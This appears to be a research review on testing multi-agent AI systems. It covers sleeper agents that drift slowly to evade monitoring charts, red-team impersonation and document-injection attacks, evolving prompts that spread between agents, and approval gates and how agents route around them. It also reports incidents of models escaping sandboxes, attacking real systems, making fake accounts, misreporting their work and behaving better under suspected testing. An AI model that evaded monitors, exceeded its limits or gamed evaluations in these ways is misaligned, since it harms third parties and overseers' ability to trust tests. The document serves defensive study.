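To attack the group, Helm and colleagues turned one of the five agents into a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until a set time. From step 400, it sometimes answers a question with a fixed false phrase. The chance of this rises to 75% over 100 steps in the fast attack and over 800 steps in the slow one. Other agents store the phrase as an answer and may repeat it when asked.

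The researchers simulated 100 runs with no attack, 100 with the fast attack and 100 with the slow one. With k set to 2, 3 and 5, they calculated the share of runs in which the chart raised an alarm at each step, and plotted the results as curves instead of reporting a single detection rate. The fast attack caused a sharp rise in alarms at all three settings. The slow attack caused fewer alarms than the fast one at every setting, and with k at 5 its curve was almost the same as the curve for no attack.

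The lower alarm rates at k = 2 and k = 3 are better evidence than the result for k = 5 that going slowly helps the attacker. At k = 5 the chart almost never raises an alarm, so it will miss many kinds of attack, not just slow ones. If the statistic were independent from step to step and normally distributed, it would give a false alarm on about 5% of readings at k = 2, 0.3% at k = 3 and roughly one in a million at k = 5.

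The sleeper agent follows a schedule set before the run and cannot see the chart, so this is fixed-attack testing with two attacks. An adaptive attacker could show how serious the chart's weakness is, for example by searching for the fastest schedule that avoids an alarm.

Helm and colleagues also calculated the positions after each run ended, using data from all its steps. A chart in live use would have to place each new step without data from later steps, and the study did not test that.

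### How moving limits absorb an attack

To see why speed matters, suppose the statistic normally has a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker wants to shift its average by 8. The chart uses k = 3 and calculates its limits from the previous 200 readings.

If the attacker spreads the shift over 800 readings, the average rises by 0.01 with each reading. The middle of the reference period is about 100 readings back, so a new reading is on average only 1 above the mean it is compared with. The drift also makes the readings in the reference period vary more, which widens the limits. The table gives the approximate share of readings that raise an alarm during the shift.

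| Length of the attack | Limits from the last 200 readings | Fixed limits |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 readings | 10% | 62% |
| 800 readings | 0.8% | 62% |
| 8,000 readings | 0.3% | 62% |

All three attacks reach the same end state. With moving limits, the slowest attack causes no more alarms than ordinary noise. Fixed limits catch all three, but they would also raise alarms if the agents had learned something new.

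Even a sudden shift is detectable only for a while, because once all 200 readings in the reference period come from after the shift, the new level becomes the chart's baseline. A cumulative-sum test, which limits small, steady deviations at industrial plants, has the same problem if its baseline comes from recent data.

Helm and colleagues prove a general version of this result. An attacker with enough sleeper agents can move the group by any amount up to a ceiling, while keeping the alarm rate as close as it likes to the rate without an attack. It does so by spreading the same expected number of false answers over a longer time. They assume that the effect depends on the number of false answers and not on the time between them. This assumption is doubtful for agents that prefer recent information, because a correct answer may replace a false one before the next false one arrives. They acknowledge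 that they did not derive their assumptions from the behaviour of real agents.

They also conjecture that no monitor can both ignore legitimate learning and catch every attacker. Even if this is true, a developer can do better than this chart, because the statistic measures only how much the answers change and not whether they are correct. In the simulation, 40 questions have permanent correct answers. A developer who regularly checked the agents against those answers would notice a fall in accuracy, however slow. Reid and colleagues recommend a control of this kind, which periodically compares agents' facts with an outside source. The attacker's best response would be to give false answers only to questions that the developer cannot check.

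### A cheap stand-in for the language model

Helm and colleagues replaced the language model with a short program for their 300 simulations because using a real model would have cost too much. The program looks up the three most relevant entries in an agent's memory. If they include the false phrase as an answer to the question, it repeats the phrase with 80% probability. Otherwise it gives the highest-ranked answer to that question, or "I don't know" if there is none. They chose 80% because the real model, GPT-4o-mini, repeated the phrase about that often. The agents' accuracy was almost identical with the program and with GPT-4o-mini.

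The program passes on the false phrase more than 80% of the time, because when that phrase is the highest-ranked answer, the program gives it even if the 80% draw comes out against it. The draw matters only when a correct answer ranks higher.

The pass-on rate has a large effect on how far an error travels. If each of five agents in a chain repeats a false answer 80% of the time, the answer has a 33% chance (0.8^5) of reaching the end. At a rate of 20%, the chance is 0.03%. Helm and colleagues measured the rate for only one model and one phrase, so to predict how errors spread in another system, a developer needs to measure it there.

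The stand-in also allowed simulations of very large groups. In a network of 100,000 agents, each in contact with about 1,000 others, 100 sleeper agents got the false phrase into the memories of 57% of the rest. The chart raised no more alarms than in matching runs without an attack. The 57% includes any agent whose memory held the phrase as the answer to even one of 500 questions, so it does not mean that 57% of answers were wrong.

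The phrase also spread further when agents had more contacts. With 10 sleeper agents among 10,000, it reached 10% of the others when each agent had about nine contacts and 58% when each had about 1,000. A developer could therefore slow the spread by letting each agent exchange messages only with the agents it needs. But when only 50 questions were in circulation, a single sleeper agent contaminated every other agent at every network size the team tried, even when each had only about nine contacts. That attack was not entirely hidden, because it raised the number of alarms by 40% to 80% in networks of 1,000 agents or more.

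### Twenty researchers against six agents

Human attackers adapt, and they can exploit details that a simulation leaves out. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents in a live laboratory. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had email accounts, long-term memory and control of their own virtual computers. They communicated with people and one another on the chat service Discord.

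In one attack, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent refused to cooperate because the researcher's permanent user number did not match the owner's. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There, the agent had no record of the earlier attempt and did not check the number. It followed instructions to delete its memory and settings files and to give the researcher administrative access. A test that stopped after the first refusal would have recorded that the agent passed.

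A second attack used a shared document. A researcher persuaded the same agent to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to save a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added special days with their own rules. On the "Agents' Security Test Day", the agent was supposed to get other agents to shut down, so it sent one of them a manipulative email. It also sent another agent the link to the constitution without being asked. Inspecting the document when the agent first saved the link would not have revealed the later instructions.

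The third attack took place after the two weeks ended. A researcher posed as the owner, reported an invented emergency involving a named man, and told the agent to warn everyone it could. The agent emailed the accusation to its contacts, and within minutes several people in the study were asking about it. The agent also tried to post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but could not because of a suspended account.

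Messages between agents also helped the defence. One agent refused a researcher's request to move a file, while another complied. When the two discussed the request, the first warned that the researcher was probing their systems, and the second adopted the stricter policy. In another case, a researcher emailed both agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both rejected the claim, but their method would have led them to trust the impostor if the owner's Discord account really had been stolen. They asked that account whether it was genuine, and then each treated the other's agreement as further support.

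Shapira and colleagues report at least ten serious security breaches, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them because the researchers chose their own targets and methods, changed their approach as they went, and did not document every failed attempt. Several had tried to impersonate the owner without success before one found the gap between channels. The three attacks described here all succeeded against the same agent, which ran on Kimi K2.5, so they do not show how the agents that ran on Claude would have responded. Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that such failures exist, which takes only one example, rather than to estimate rates.

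The exercise also lacked a comparison with isolated agents. The impersonation would presumably have worked without the other five agents. The constitution is a clearer case of a group weakness, because one compromised agent started to spread the attacker's document to others.

### Breeding messages that spread

An automated attacker can search for messages that spread well. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested six coding agents that worked on a shared project and could message one another privately. The researchers gave one agent instructions to promote an idea, such as whale welfare or AI dominance over humans. A language model then rewrote these instructions over several generations, keeping the versions that spread best.

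Each agent had 30 turns. Another model then read each agent's memory file and scored it from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, which meant the file clearly promoted the idea. This strict measure misses agents that act on an idea without writing it down.

Harmless ideas generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. A developer who relies on such a warning should rerun the search with the warning in place, since many defences of single agents failed only when the attack adapted to them.

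The spread also depended on the group's layout. Few agents adopted the idea when the infected agent could contact only one other, which was connected to the rest. But the researchers had bred the messages in a group where the infected agent could reach everyone. Messages bred for the single-contact layout might have spread further, so the low figure does not show that this layout reliably limits the spread.

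Papadopoulos and colleagues adapted their attacks but studied how false information spread within groups. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested fixed attacks on both a single robot and a team. In a simulated kitchen, they added false text to what a robot observed, such as a notice that a mug and an egg were contaminated and should be broken. One language model controlled all the robots and received their observations in a single prompt, so text seen by one robot could change what the others did. Giving each robot its own call to the model made the attacks less successful but did not stop them.

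That study used GPT-4o-mini and ran each attack only five times, so an apparent success for the defence may be luck. A developer would learn more by testing the same adaptive attacker, with the same budget, against both a single agent and a group. Neither experiment did this.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 ways of attacking a system of six agents. Four changes to the system's design reduced the average success rate of these attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%. However, a real attacker would choose the most effective attack rather than an average one.

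### When no organisation controls every agent

In all these tests, the researchers controlled every agent, which a company may not be able to do. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. A company can move from the first situation to the second or third without changing its own software. If a supplier starts using an agent to send its invoices, the invoice company's two agents become part of a larger system that the company cannot test on its own.

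The organisations usually cannot inspect one another's agents, and each keeps its own logs. An error that starts in one company and causes a loss in another may therefore look like ordinary messages in both sets of logs. Even when the data is correct, agents that pass their own companies' tests can misunderstand each other. In an example from the Australian report, a buyer's agent orders 18 units of coffee for delivery on 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads the order as 18 crates on 3 July.

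Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations with shared rules agree on what important terms mean, set up a common test environment and attack the combined system together. In one of these tests, the testers would deliberately compromise an agent at the start to see how far malicious instructions spread. The recommendations come from published research and discussions with industry, not from trials of joint testing. In mid-2026, the organisations Reid and colleagues consulted still rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, so there was little practical experience to draw on. Companies that compete or negotiate with one another may also be reluctant to reveal how their agents work.

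On the open internet, nobody can require the other side to take part in a test, and attacks on agents are already common. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempted prompt injections on Moltbook within 72 hours, although the count does not show how many succeeded.

The invoice company can still test its own side by letting an adaptive attacker write every message the supplier's agent sends, then measuring how much money the attacker obtains before the payment limits stop it. This test covers both a dishonest supplier and an honest one whose agent has been hijacked. But it would not show what happens when the company's own agents pass a false statement to the supplier, because the damage would occur in a system the company cannot see.

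## Approval gates for agent actions: what fixed attack suites can show

The payment limits that protect the invoice company from a supplier's hijacked agent are a simple example of an approval gate. A gate is a program between an agent and its tools. When the agent proposes an action, such as a transfer to an account, the gate applies written rules and either allows the action, refuses it or sends it to a human. The gate in *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026), for example, reads the caller's identity and role, the tool and its arguments, the target, and counts of recent calls.

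Some gates also demand evidence. Before the payer transfers money, a gate might check four things:

- identity: the request comes from the payer, not from another program using its name;
- authority: a manager approved the payment, and the agents did not approve it themselves;
- freshness: nobody has withdrawn the approval since the payer read it;
- matching parameters: the amount and the account are the ones the manager approved.

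Rules can conflict, so a gate needs an order of precedence. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a gate that refuses an action if any matching rule prohibits it. Otherwise, the gate sends the action to a human if a rule requires review, evidence is missing or no rule covers the action. All other actions run automatically. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a gate already in use on a scientific computing platform, where agents can freely edit files in the user's project folders. They must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because they could otherwise change their own permissions.

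Most of the evidence that approval gates work comes from tests with fixed attacks. *guardscope* (2026) counts only one published adaptive test of a gate that enforces written policy, a small trial of Progent by Narisetty and colleagues. That count may be slightly too low, because *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes an attacker that kept rewriting its text and succeeded in about 10% of bank scenarios when a language model had chosen the policy.

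### Four permitted calls, one violation

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed of the fixed-attack tests, reported in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*. Runtime verification means checking a program against formal rules while it runs. The team built a gate for agents in three simulated domains: evacuating casualties, moving military supplies, and handling personal data under EU privacy law.

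In one attack, the agent makes four calls. It requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. Each call is permissible by itself. But the free text of the amended list mentions ammunition, and a medical aircraft that carries ammunition may not display the marking. Three checks work together to catch this:

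- The spatial check covers where an aircraft may go and where a record may travel. It treats a casualty record as exposed once an open data channel leads to a partner who must not have it, even before the record moves.
- The temporal check covers what must have happened earlier and how recently. For example, an aircraft needs clearance before launch, and an urgent casualty must leave within an hour.
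- The text check covers what free text says, such as whether a supposedly anonymous summary still identifies a patient.

The gate applies each proposed call to a copy of the simulated world, runs the checks on the result, and carries out the call only if the result passes. It can therefore block the fourth call before the aircraft crosses the line.

The text check searches for words on a fixed list, so the gate treats some of its findings as presumed violations rather than definite ones. The default setting sends presumed violations to a human, and the precautionary setting refuses them.

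### Why nine attacks could not support a rate

The team wrote nine attacks and nine benign runs for each of two military domains, medical and supply. The results were identical in both, but the team deliberately copied the supply attacks from the medical ones, so the second domain does not double the effective sample size.

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded, of 9 | Benign runs refused, of 9 |
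|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| Any one of the three | 7 | 0 |
| Spatial and temporal | 5 | 0 |
| Temporal and text | 4 | 0 |
| Spatial and text | 3 | 0 |
| All three, default setting | 1 | 0 |
| All three, precautionary setting | 0 | 0 |
| A simpler gate that judges each call alone | 6 | 3 |

The team counted one attack as successful under the default setting only because they treated sending it to a human as a failure to stop it. This choice can change a study's conclusions. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a rule-based gate and four language models on 1,119 labelled actions. GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if "send to a human" counted as a catch and 9.8% if it did not. Changing the definition reversed five of the study's conclusions. Which figure is right depends on what the human does next, which Yang did not test.

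None of the nine attacks succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as 29.9%, based on the 95% interval that Kekatos and colleagues use. Even that limit assumes that the nine attacks are a random sample, when the team wrote them to test particular rules.

The researchers therefore wrote a program that generated 400 runs per military domain. Judging by the published intervals, roughly 210 of these were attacks and 190 were benign. The program varied distances, deadlines, approvals and open data channels, and inserted harmless calls at random. The full set of checks missed no attacks and refused no benign runs, which lowered the upper limits of the intervals to 1.8% for missed attacks and 2.0% for false alarms. Single checks missed between 71.4% and 85.4% of attacks, and the best pair missed 27.7%.

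These percentages largely reflect the mix of attacks. The program drew its runs from seven families, each built around one of the designed attacks. The miss rates are close to 5/7, 6/7 and 2/7, as expected if each check caught nearly every attack in some families and almost none in the others.

Similarly, the zeros show only that the gate still works when the details of seven known attacks change. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a suite designed against a specification "will flatter it", and that an attacker could defeat the text check by paraphrasing. When they removed that check but still supplied correct labels for the records, three of the nine attacks succeeded, so an attacker who paraphrased well could probably succeed with at least those three.

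### Thirty-three refusals out of 33

The random benign runs exposed a fault that the hand-written ones had missed. An agent could share a casualty record with a partner by releasing it directly or by opening a data channel, and both required prior authority. For a direct release, the gate looked up the authority under the partner's name. For a channel, it looked under the name of the partner's security domain, so it found nothing even when the agent had the authority.

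In the hand-written attack, the agent had no authority, so the gate's refusal looked correct. In the random benign runs, the agent obtained the authority first, and the gate still refused 33 out of 33. Correcting the lookup changed no results in the hand-written suite.

Any refusal passes an attack test, whatever the reason for it, so only benign runs could expose this fault. The gate had passed all nine hand-written benign runs, so a few were not enough. The random runs worked better because each benign run came from the same family as an attack and differed from it only in the fact that made it legitimate.

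Freshness checks show how much over-blocking an attack test can hide. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) simulated database changes that happen after an agent reads a record but before it acts. Suppose the agent reads that a file has passed validation and is about to publish it. Publishing is still safe if somebody adds an audit note in the meantime, but not if the file fails a new validation. Both events change the record's version number.

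| Condition for letting the action run | Unsafe actions that ran | Safe actions blocked after a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| The database's global change counter is the same | 0% | 100% |
| The record's version number is the same | 0% | 80% |
| The facts that made the action safe still hold | 0% | 0% |

The three checks would rank equally in a test with only harmful changes, and adding benign changes makes the last one look clearly best. But when the team tried five hazards that its rules did not cover, such as an expired approval, the last check let all five through. The version check blocked three of them because it blocks any action on a record that has changed, so over-blocking can protect against hazards that nobody listed.

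Scripted benign runs can also understate how much a gate disrupts harmless work. When Kekatos and colleagues connected their gate to a small language model, the gate refused an average of 4.6 calls per run with no attack, compared with 2.4 under attack. Some of those calls may have deserved refusal, but the team concludes that most of the disruption affected harmless work.

Refusing a mission is sometimes correct, however. In 400 further simulated missions, a planner that had no information about the rules broke them 77% of the time without the gate and never with it. The gate reduced deliveries from 100% to 85%, but in every failed mission the planner had no permitted destination within reach.

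### Routes around the checks

After finishing the main tests, Kekatos and colleagues looked for ways around the gate and found two serious ones. The three tools for creating, copying and summarising records could each put a record in a forbidden place without triggering the spatial check. An agent could also give itself the authority to release a record. A live agent had found one of these routes by accident when it opened a channel before creating the record.

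The team repaired both faults and repeated all its measurements. The gate now records who issued each authority and rejects any that the agent issued itself. The attack suite had revealed neither fault because it tested whether the rules worked, not whether every tool had to obey them.

A suite's score can also leave out harm. In *NOMOS* (2026), no malicious action got past the gate according to the score for AgentDojo's bank, yet injected instructions had diverted payments to people the user had paid before. *False Floors* (2026) tested four protective settings, including user confirmation and a ban on network access, on the same 130 episodes, and no attack succeeded under any of them. But none of the 520 logs shows a technical block, such as a permission error, and 86 contain wording about the policy. The agent may have declined after reading the rule, in which case a more persuasive attack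 might succeed.

### Permission for one exact action

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) focuses on the gap between approving an action and carrying it out. An agent with permission to take a test server out of service might try to use that permission on a production database. The gate requires a signed permission for one exact action, checks every parameter of the request against it, and marks the permission as used before sending the request.

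He and Yu wrote twelve scripted tests for an approval gate. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, so a script sent the harmful requests and did not change them after refusals. The gate rejected forged approvals, altered targets and altered parameters. When 32 requests tried to use the same permission at once, only one went through. When a reply was lost after an action had succeeded, the gate refused a second attempt.

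He and Yu do not claim an attack success rate, and twelve scripted tests could not support one. The tests do not adapt, but this matters less here than it would for a filter that judges wording, because ordinary code compares the parameters. He and Yu also prove that nobody can use a permission twice, provided that every gateway shares one record of used permissions and nobody can restore an older copy of it. The tests check that the program follows this design. They ran on one computer against a mock target, so they do not show that a real deployment would close every other route to the database.

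In another of the twelve tests, He and Yu deliberately made the approval policy too permissive, so the harmful action received a valid permission and ran. An adaptive attacker would therefore gain little by altering approved requests and would do better to get a harmful one approved.

### When developers write the cases and the answers

The attacks on VeriWeave Govern targeted the evidence itself. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues generated 60,000 synthetic cases, including attacks that used expired documents, forged signatures, contradictory records and large numbers of irrelevant files. The gate allowed no case that it should have blocked. The attacks did not adapt, and the correct answers came from a policy with the same rules that the gate enforces, as the team acknowledges. The result is therefore good evidence that the software follows its rules but weak evidence that the rules are sufficient.

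The team also removed one control at a time.

| Control removed | Wrongly allowed, share of all cases | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence check | 28.7% | 57.2% |
| Priority of prohibitions | 21.2% | 0% |
| Human review of unknown actions | 12.8% | 14.3% |
| Human review of high-impact actions | 8.9% | 0% |
| Use of the policy in force at the time | 6.7% | 0% |
| Contradiction check | 0.1% | 0.7% |

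The attacks did not depend on three of the six controls, and the failures appeared in other cases. A developer who looked only at the attack success rate would wrongly conclude that those three controls were useless.

For a separate set of 150 cases based on EU and Austrian law, two people independently judged the correct decision without seeing the gate's answers. They agreed on every case and would have allowed 80 of the actions. The gate sent 30 of those 80 to a human, a false alarm rate of 37.5%. The developers' provisional labels had also marked 30 such cases for review, so the gate would have appeared to make no errors if tested against those labels. It wrongly allowed none of the other 70 actions, which by the rule of three puts the rate of wrong approvals at no more than about 4% for similar cases.

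The language model Gemma 4 31B sent only one of the 80 cases to a human and allowed nothing it should not have. However, no attacker in the test adapted text to the model, and adaptive attacks had defeated many defences that relied on a model's judgement.

Yang's results suggest that where test cases come from can matter more than how many there are. The study's rule-based gate missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two sets that its developers had used to tune or patch its 174 rules. In a set covering cloud services and other areas that the rules did not target, it missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions (52.9%), even though no attacker was trying to evade it.

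Yang also found that combining different kinds of check helped more than combining similar ones. The rules missed 13.4% of dangerous actions and one of the language models missed 10.5%, but together they missed only 1.3%. Two language models that each missed 10.5% still missed 5.2% together. Yang warns that an adaptive attacker could search for actions that every check misses, and so could get more than 1.3% of dangerous actions through.

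### Attackers that refused to attack

Replacing a fixed suite with AI attackers can fail because the attackers may refuse the task. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) describes a project in which AI agents write programs that check mathematical proofs. No human reads the code, so the agents' work must pass gates before it is accepted. One gate, for example, blocks changes to an approved specification. Philipp first told AI agents to deceive the gates, but the agents' safety guardrails made them refuse or halt the work. A fixed catalogue of planted faults, written by the AI agent that coordinated the project, replaced these attackers.

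The catalogue still exposed six gaps. None of the 44 planted attacks on the proof checkers and the translation step succeeded, but 14 of the 17 on the gates that enforce the project's rules did. One gate blocked an edit made with an editing tool but allowed the same edit through a typed command. After the repairs, the gates stopped every attack in the catalogue.

Philipp writes that a fixed catalogue of attacks "cannot find attacks that nobody thought of", though autonomous attackers might. If the gates stop the same attacks after a repair, that does not show they would stop the next variant.

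Before the guardrails intervened in this project, for example, one attacker agent altered a function so that it could print "verified" for a rejected proof, and then reported that it had created nothing. The first repair locked the code inside such functions. An outside reviewer then found two variants that got past it, one of which put the false message in a separate function that the locked code called.

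An agent can also adapt without hostile instructions. When a guard blocked the coordinating agent from deleting a leftover attack, the agent tried a lower-level command that the guard did not cover. A different permission check stopped that command.

Testers who use AI attackers should therefore read the logs as well as count successes. An attacker agent that declines the task or barely tries can produce the same success count as a determined attacker facing a strong gate. Planting a known weakness, as the invoice company could do by removing its daily cap, helps testers distinguish the two cases.

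### What fixed suites do better

A fixed suite is better than an adaptive attacker for checking whether a change has broken something. Because its cases stay the same, any difference in decisions must come from the change, whereas an adaptive attacker may do better or worse on a second run by luck. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend running stored cases under a proposed policy and listing every action that it would newly allow, review or deny. Developers can then find new vulnerabilities and false alarms before the policy takes effect.

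Fixed suites are also quick and inexpensive to run. Kekatos and colleagues' gate takes about five microseconds per call, so it can check hundreds of scripted runs in well under a second. An adaptive attacker that needs hundreds of language model replies per scenario is far too slow and expensive to run after every small edit.

Many properties of an approval gate have a single correct result, however clever the attacker is. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes two tests of such properties, which run automatically when the software changes. One checks that an action that needs approval stops before it has any effect, and the other checks that the system responds correctly to both approval and refusal.

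Testers can add successful attacks to the suite as new cases. Philipp added a test for each of the six gaps. Kekatos and colleagues now test every tool that can place a record, and require the gate to refuse a forbidden destination. The invoice company could do the same for its cap of 5,000 dollars per supplier per day. Its suite would include two bills of 4,990 dollars from one supplier, where the gate must hold the second, and two bills of that amount from different suppliers, where the gate must let both through.

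## When the test environment leaks or the system recognises it

The invoice company can send itself false bills of 4,990 dollars because the bank in its tests is simulated and no real money moves. Such tests are safe only if the system's actions stay inside the simulation, and the results apply to real use only if the system behaves the same way there. In 2026, AI developers and government testers learned that they could not assume either condition would hold.

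### A false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website for tips about unsolved murders. It wrote that it had seen "someone matching the description" in the area, although the site described no suspect. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A list of forbidden actions, like a list of attacks, covers only what its writers thought of.

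Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so a spam filter unrelated to the test blocked a tip that the test's own safeguards should have stopped.

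The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had also run commands on an outside server through a basic software flaw, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on their tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

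In most of these cases, Claude couldn't complete a task and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. An adaptive attacker works around restrictions on purpose. A test environment therefore has to withstand the system under test, even when nobody has told that system to attack anything.

### Told they were offline

More serious leaks had become known over the summer. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published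 a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as it usually did at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

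Finding the leaks was slow here too. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a group of transcripts it had overlooked, from runs that also had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, sent 9.2 million of them to a second stage of review, and found nothing else as severe. The records had existed for up to seven months, but Anthropic had no check that reviewed them in time to stop an incident.

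The accidents also revealed behaviour that the planned tests had missed. Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never deliberately run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope, so that combination arose only by mistake.

### What testers should seal and record

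The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* in November 2026. The guidance covers tests in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests with the model's safeguards reduced or switched off. The agency advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its access, limit its permissions, and issue short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly. It also advises them to monitor the agent's activity, rehearse an emergency shutdown that isolates the affected systems, and use lessons from incidents to improve later tests. It warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

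The rules in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) are more specific. The company acknowledges that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers of models with reduced security safeguards to do the following:

- run the test without internet access by default, with a connection only to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation;
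- let the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment;
- confirm that the task can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when it can't;
- state which targets and actions are permitted;
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if it goes out of bounds.

Anthropic also wants boundaries phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of facts ("You do not have internet access"), because a factual claim can turn out to be false. The models in the summer incidents had been told they were offline but turned out to have internet access, which may have led them to treat everything they saw as possibly fake.

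The invoice company could add a simple second layer by giving the payer test credentials that the real bank rejects. A transfer would then fail even if somebody had left the network connection open.

### A model that suspects a test

Sealing the test environment does not help if the model notices that it is sealed and behaves better as a result. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended.

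Considering the possibility is not the same as acting on it. If s is the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, then

measured rate of misbehaviour = s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when not).

The suspicion matters only if the two rates differ. A small experiment suggests that they differ in Claude Fable 5.2, a recent model, but hardly at all in the version before it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. In one of the two conditions, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

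| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

peralice calls the result very tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work and one environment. Still, it shows how much a test could hide. Suppose an agent misbehaves 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96% of test runs but only 10% of real tasks, the test will report a rate of 8%, and the rate in use will be 31%.

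Testers might look only at runs in which the model recorded no suspicion that it was being tested. If 40 of 1,000 runs met that condition, finding no failures in them would rule out only failure rates above about 7.5%. Those runs may also be unusual, or the model may have suspected a test without writing it down.

Suspicion can also distort comparisons between models. On a set of tasks designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. This gap may overstate the difference in their honesty, because Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 does.

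In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic measured how often a model's awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. Reviewers with tools for reading the model's internal state found this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic does not say whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the audit results for the distortion.

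### When the simulation becomes an excuse

Suspicion can also make a system's behaviour look worse in a test than it would be in real use. Shooting at targets in a video game does not make a person dangerous, and a model that attacks a server it believes is simulated might be equally harmless. Anthropic initially gave roughly this explanation for the summer incidents, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated.

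Anthropic changed its mind after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with edited evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and the model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

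Newer models are harder to judge. In a simulated copy of one of the exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30%, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The newer models might be safer in reality than the 30% suggests, or they might also call a real environment simulated and misbehave there. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. If they recognised it, some of the improvement would disappear in use.

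A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens a good result more than a bad one, because the model may be behaving well only for the test. If it behaves badly anyway, testers have at least found something it can do and did not hold back from doing.

### Why a filter's result carries over better

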